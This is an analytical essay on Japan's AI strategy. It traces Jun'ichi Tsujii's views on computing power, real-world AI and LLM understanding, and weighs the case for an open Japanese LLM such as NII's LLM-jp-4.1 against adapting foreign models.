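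China is also well behind the United States in computing power, although Tsujii's slides group American and Chinese AI together as the kind to avoid copying. Pilz and colleagues put the American share of AI supercomputing at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15, and describe Japan's role as marginal. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus.

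Japan could rent more computing power instead of building it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Takano and colleagues say that Japanese cloud companies are growing too, and that ABCI should therefore concentrate on ambitious research of national importance and on helping start-ups. Japan wouldn't need to run a data centre for the computing it rented, but it would still have to pay for it, and the American companies have far more money.

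Demand has also outgrown Japan's public computers. Takano and colleagues admit that the earlier ABCI could not meet requests for generative AI work promptly. In February 2026, MEXT's *AI for Science に不可欠な計算基盤の環境整備* described the computers that 14 Japanese institutions share as already under strain. The ministry had 7.6 billion yen to spend, mainly on two or three new clusters of about 500 GPUs each.

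RIKEN plans to replace its supercomputer Fugaku around 2030 with one that delivers at least 50 exaflops for AI, according to a March 2026 document from MEXT's science council, 科学技術・学術審議会. If current trends continue, Pilz and colleagues expect the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 to reach 20,000 exaflops. The two figures are not directly comparable, since RIKEN's is for performance in use and the other is a theoretical peak, but the gap is 400-fold, so the leading machine would almost certainly still be far more powerful. Public computing has let Japanese groups do research that they could not otherwise have afforded, including training some of the country's own language models, but it has not broken up the concentration of data, computing power and talent.

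Tsujii's forecast about real-world AI has a more mixed record. AI did spread into medicine, manufacturing and transport, as he said it would, and hospitals and factories still hold data that internet companies lack. Figures on chips don't measure who leads in robotics or medical AI, where access to patients and production lines matters a great deal. But in protein research, a field close to drug discovery, expertise gave teams little protection against an internet company once the data was open. In 2016 an AIRC team came first in one category of an international contest, for predicting how several proteins fit together. Four years later AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, won the contest's main category, for single proteins, by a wide margin. Much of the data for that work was public, so DeepMind did not need a hospital's permission.

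His prediction about specialised models was less accurate. One large language model can now translate a patent, a hotel notice and a medical leaflet, and no company needs 9,900 separate models to cover 100 languages. Specialised data and fine-tuning remain useful, but the general model can do much more without them than Tsujii expected in 2017. AIST's engineers have adjusted to this, and Takano and colleagues want to use ABCI 3.0 to build large general models from images, sound and sensor readings collected in places such as factories and transport systems. Their plan keeps Tsujii's idea that Japan should exploit its real-world data, but it depends more heavily on computing power, where Japan is furthest behind.

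## What has he said since ChatGPT, and where does it leave the case for Japanese models?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Tsujii has since written mostly about the technology behind it, the large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next word by training on a very large amount of text, and can then do many language tasks. In his 2025 yearbook essay, *言語処理から見たマルチモーダルAI* ("Multimodal AI as seen from language processing"), he describes LLM development as a contest in which giant IT companies, states and specialised start-ups are spending huge sums. He does not say whether Japan should enter it with its own models. Most of the essay examines whether LLMs understand what they read, using examples from translation, his own field.

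In one test, Tsujii had the LLM he uses translate into English a Japanese request to turn off a lamp. The Japanese phrase for "the lamp on the table" also covers a lamp hanging over the table, so the translator has to know where the lamp is. The model wrote "the lamp on the table". When Tsujii told it beforehand that the lamp hung from the ceiling, it wrote "above" instead of "on" and could explain why.

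Another test is a short story in which men break into a house where women live. In one version, "they" take the money and leave at the end, and in the other, "they" call the police. Japanese can use different words for a group of men and a group of women, so the translator must decide who "they" are. The model translated "they" as the burglars in the first version and the residents in the second, as a person would. Its response also criticized the English. When asked to improve it, the model used "the intruders" for the men, a word that was not in the original.

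Tsujii concludes that LLMs can hold general knowledge about situations and apply it to a particular text. He calls this ability fundamental to human intelligence and credits it for the success of LLMs. During an earlier AI boom, researchers proposed translation based on understanding but gave it up as technically impossible, and he says the idea became almost taboo. His examples show that LLMs now have the ability, but not how reliable it is, because he chose a handful of cases from one unnamed system and gives no failure rate. He also describes asking the model to polish an email to a foreign acquaintance. The first version was too stiff and the second too familiar, so he had to combine them himself.

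### A change of mind about understanding

Two years earlier he had been much less impressed. In *ChatGPT革命* ("The ChatGPT revolution"), Tsujii (2023) gave his personal impression that talk of superintelligence was "hype", and wrote that LLMs had no ability to understand. In his view, they worked in a "shadow world" of language, rearranging what people had written about reality without checking whether it was true.

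Part of the difference is in what he means by "understanding". In 2023 it included judging whether a text is true and forming new knowledge from that judgement, while in 2025 it meant working out what a text describes, which a system could do without being able to judge whether the text is true. But he also seems to have changed his mind. In 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT behaved "as if" it understood instructions, and in 2025 he dropped the "as if", which is reasonable given how much the models had improved.

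The change also affects an argument he had made about Japan. In his 2022 essay, *科学・工学と人工知能技術の融合を目指して* ("Towards integration of science and technology with AI systems"), Tsujii wrote that a system which learns only from examples does well inside the range of its data and badly outside it. Researchers at his centre had trained a neural network to predict the properties of organic molecules from their structure. It was accurate for small molecules, which had plenty of measurements, but made large errors on big ones. A second network, also trained on small molecules but with an intermediate step taken from quantum chemistry, predicted the big ones well. Tsujii thought Japan could build original AI in this way because it had excellent scientists and engineers in many fields.

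LLMs weaken the general lesson, since they acquired a broad ability from text without anyone building in a theory of language. But they don't overturn the chemistry result. Nobody has measured most large molecules, so a model has little data to copy, and a good theory can still make up for the missing data.

In 2025 Tsujii expected the next step to be joining language with vision, sound and action. His example is a robot told to take the apple from the table and put it on a shelf. The robot has to connect the word "apple" to what apples generally look like and weigh, then find the particular apple in front of it and grip it properly. He also mentions call centres, where a system that reads only text cannot tell that a customer is angry or in a hurry. He thought the general problem was hard and that the first uses would be in restricted settings. He wrote that AIST was already working on this.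 The work is close to what he used to call real-world AI, except that a general language model now does much of the processing.

### What his arguments imply for a Japanese LLM

Tsujii does not discuss domestic LLMs in any of his four yearbook essays from 2022 to 2025. He is also not listed as an author in any of five issues of the journal of AAMT, the Asia-Pacific machine translation association, published between November 2023 and May 2026, although he chairs a study group on patent translation that AAMT runs with Japio. Any view he holds on Japanese models therefore has to be inferred from his other arguments, which support more than one conclusion.

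Japio (2022) lists Tsujii as AIRC's director and Japio (2023) lists him only as a Fellow, so he probably left the post between late 2022 and mid-2023 and was freer to give his opinions afterwards.

Tsujii comes closest to addressing this question in his 2023 essay, which describes ChatGPT as having three layers. The bottom layer is the LLM, which has learned to continue a text. The middle layer is further training, in which people supply correct examples or compare the model's answers, so that it does what users want. The top layer is the instructions that users type. The bottom two layers are expensive because developers have to collect and clean enormous amounts of text, pay for computing, and pay people to judge the results. OpenAI's team for the middle layer was almost as large as the one that built the LLM. Tsujii concluded that only giant IT companies could follow OpenAI for the time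 being.

He disliked the result because those companies kept their data and methods private, which made an already opaque technology harder to study. He noted that many public bodies and some companies were responding with open and transparent development, and he hoped this would grow. He doesn't mention Japan here, but an open Japanese model from a public institute is the kind of project he was welcoming. His support for open development, his earlier worries about concentration and his call for state leadership together favour public funding for an open Japanese LLM, to study the technology rather than to beat OpenAI.

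His 2024 essay, *人間中心の人工知能―再考* ("Human-centred AI reconsidered"), adds a reason based on values. Tsujii presents it as personal thoughts on a subject outside his expertise. He writes that society cannot leave AI entirely to companies that put profit first, and sees a danger that authoritarian states or giant companies will monopolise it. He objects to a single organisation deciding which values are desirable and training everyone who rates a model's answers to apply them. He wants a broader way to reach social consensus.

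He also gives evidence that people's expectations differ by country. He worked on e-VITA, a European and Japanese project to build a talking health coach for older people. The Japanese participants more often treated the robot as a partner. They told it what they had done and wanted praise or encouragement. They also forgave its mistakes and enjoyed its progress, as if it were a child. He suspected that Europeans and Americans were keener on humans managing AI from above, perhaps because of Christianity. That explanation is speculative, but if users do differ in this way, developers in California may not choose the manner that suits older people in Japan. A Japanese developer wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because Tsujii's objection would still apply if a ministry or SoftBank chose the values on its own.

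Tsujii's own use of ChatGPT supports the cheaper approach of using an existing foreign model. The e-VITA system takes its health advice only from guidelines by bodies such as the World Health Organization and Harvard Medical School. In 2023 he reported that his team was using ChatGPT to put this advice into natural, simpler language, with good results. Keeping the health advice separate from the language model reduced the risk of invented facts. The team also provided a useful service to Japanese and European users without training its own model.

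In the same essay he cites an OpenAI experiment in which users preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to those of one with 175 billion. Only the small model had been further trained with human feedback. This is encouraging for a country with limited computing power, since good training in the middle layer can make up for a much smaller size. But OpenAI also watched what its users asked for and trained the model to do it, which a developer with few users cannot easily copy.

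### The case for building one

Sadao Kurohashi, a language researcher at Kyoto University, made the best-known case for a Japanese LLM on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. He was speaking at an emergency panel that the Association for Natural Language Processing had called on whether ChatGPT meant the end of the field. He told his colleagues that there was no point in disparaging ChatGPT. He thought the old kind of language processing was finished and a new kind would begin that dealt more with people and society, including emotion, persuasion, education and the reliability of information. Kurohashi (2024) reproduces his slides in *LLM-jp*.

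For that work, he argued, researchers needed a completely open model. He also cited Japanese culture, economic security and the very small amount of Japanese text ChatGPT had been trained on. He concluded that Japan needed its own open LLM, trained on enough good Japanese text, with English added. The next month he became head of the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute. In May about 30 researchers started a study group called LLM-jp, which is open to anyone who shares its aims. Its members promised to publish their models, data, tools and discussions, including their failures.

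Kurohashi has kept to this argument. In June 2025 he showed the 2023 points again to an audience of biologists (Kurohashi 2025, *LLM-jp*). By November he was describing the aim as a "sovereign LLM ecosystem" built through open science and teamwork (Kurohashi 2025, *LLM-jp/NII-LLMC*). He gives security more weight than he did in 2023 by using the word "sovereign", but the method is the same.

NICT also argues from language, mainly that foreign models are biased towards English. Like Kurohashi's point about scarce Japanese text, this is an argument for training models on more Japanese. A developer can do that without starting from scratch, by taking a foreign model whose parameters are public and training it further on Japanese text.

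Economic security is a better reason to build models from scratch, but how strong a reason depends on which risk Japan is worried about. A downloaded foreign model gives some protection against a foreign company that might cut off its service, since the maker can't take the model back. But foreign developers might also stop releasing new models, and to prepare for that Japan needs people who know how to build them. That skill is hard to keep without the kind of practice LLM-jp provides.

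Openness is the strongest of Kurohashi's reasons and the closest to what Tsujii wrote in 2023. Many foreign developers publish a model's parameters without the text it learned from, so outsiders can use the model but cannot trace its behaviour to its data. NII says its LLM centre studies how the training text affects performance, how to measure Japanese ability, and how to limit the effects of altered or biased data. Researchers can do this work properly only if they know what data the model learned from.

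Japanese companies have other aims, and they disagree about how large their models should be. Hironobu Tamba, who runs the SoftBank subsidiary SB Intuitions, says in *Message from the Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development* that his company planned to finish a model with about 390 billion parameters by the end of fiscal 2024 and hoped eventually to reach about a trillion. NTT, a rival telecoms company, chose to build a small model, tsuzumi, which it announced in November 2023. NTT (2024) cites the energy that large models consume and wants a future with many small LLMs that have different strengths.

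NTT's plan is closer to the specialised systems that Tsujii expected in 2017. A small model is worth using alongside today's general models only if it is cheaper, is more private or covers a particular field better. The Japan Patent Office has an interest in this question, and in March 2026 Japio completed a study for it on whether LLMs could translate patent information. A public office choosing a model should give more weight to accuracy and cost than to where the model came from.

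### The case for using what exists

Kurohashi has no prominent opponent who argues that Japan should give up building LLMs. The closest is Takahira Yamaguchi of Kanagawa University, who told the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 that organisations were putting the technology first and often getting little benefit in the workplace. He wanted them to start with a workplace's problems and then choose from all AI techniques, not only deep learning and generative AI, and he stressed the need to train people who could do this. He wasn't talking about domestic models, but if the problem is a lack of such people, another LLM will not help much.

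ChatGPT has also strengthened Kenji Kushida's case for prioritizing skilled users of AI over builders. When he made it in 2020, a company usually needed specialists to get anything out of a language model, but now an employee can type a request in Japanese. Knowing what to ask for therefore matters more than it did, and most users are at less of a disadvantage for not having built the model.

AIST has also helped pursue a middle course. With researchers at what was then the Tokyo Institute of Technology, it developed Swallow, a series of models made by further training Meta's Llama on Japanese text. This takes far less computing than starting from scratch and lets the Japanese team benefit from Meta's spending. But the team still depends on Meta or someone else to publish the next good model, and its own models inherit whatever Meta put into Llama.

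The two sides mostly want the models for different purposes, so they disagree less than they seem to. A hospital that needs letters summarised should use whichever model works best and keeps its data safe, while a researcher who wants to know why a model makes mistakes needs its training data. The conflict is over money and computing time, and the builders should have to show what the country gets in return.

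### Where the effort stood in late 2026

The government has so far backed both. Parliament passed the AI Act in May 2025. The law mainly promotes AI, imposes no fines, and requires the government to draw up a basic plan. The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, which covers the use and development of AI, in December 2025 and revised it in 2026.

Direct support for developers began earlier. METI's GENIAC programme started on 2 February 2024, according to a timeline of AI policy that Yutaka Matsuo prepared for the government. The programme is meant to strengthen Japan's ability to develop generative AI and helps developers pay for computing power. This fits Tsujii's call for state leadership, although GENIAC supports many separate developers rather than one shared project.

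AIST was working on general pre-trained models before ChatGPT. In June 2022 Masahiro Murakawa, then AIRC's deputy director, described a project running from fiscal 2020 to 2024 that included methods for building and using such models. By March 2024 AIST was presenting LLMs as a reason to use AI more widely in manufacturing, health care and transport (AIST, 2024). AIST has mostly supplied methods and computing time on ABCI, while NII has led the best-known public effort to build a model.

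NII released the latest results of that effort on 28 September 2026. According to NII's *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026), LLM-jp-4.1 comes in three versions. Two are ordinary models with about 8.6 billion and 33.2 billion parameters. The third is a "mixture of experts" with about 32 billion parameters, which uses only some of them for each word and so needs less computation. Anyone can use the models, including commercially, under a standard open licence. NII also published the data from the last stages of training, which consists of sample answers and comparisons between better and worse answers.

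All the improvements over LLM-jp-4, which NII began releasing in April, came from those last stages. The new models are better at mathematics, science and following instructions, and they can use outside software. NII also trained them to stop adding things that nobody had asked about. In 2023, Tsujii attributed much of ChatGPT's quality to these stages of training. NII planned to offer the models on trial, mainly to researchers, through an online service from mid-October. The trial will bring in some users, but far fewer than those from whom OpenAI learned what people want.

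It is hard to say how far LLM-jp-4.1 is behind the leading foreign models, because NII reports only its progress over LLM-jp-4 models of similar size. Parameter counts don't settle the question either. The largest version has less than a fifth as many parameters as GPT-3 had in 2020, but newer training methods get much more out of a small model. NII says that an earlier model that handles images as well as text, LLM-jp-3-VILA-14B, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on some Japanese tasks. That suggests a small Japanese model can do well in Japanese, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and NII's claim doesn't cover the tasks on which the Japanese model did worse.

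This gap in the evidence matters more for some of the arguments than for others. LLM-jp is already useful to people who study language models, whether or not it is competitive, because they can see much of what went into it. But the argument that Japan needs its own model for the sake of its language depends on a Japanese model doing better than a foreign one at something Japanese users care about. NII could test this by running LLM-jp-4.1 and the best current foreign models on the same Japanese tasks, including legal, medical and cultural ones. To judge the economic security argument, Japan would also need to know how much worse off its hospitals and companies would be if they had to switch to the domestic model.
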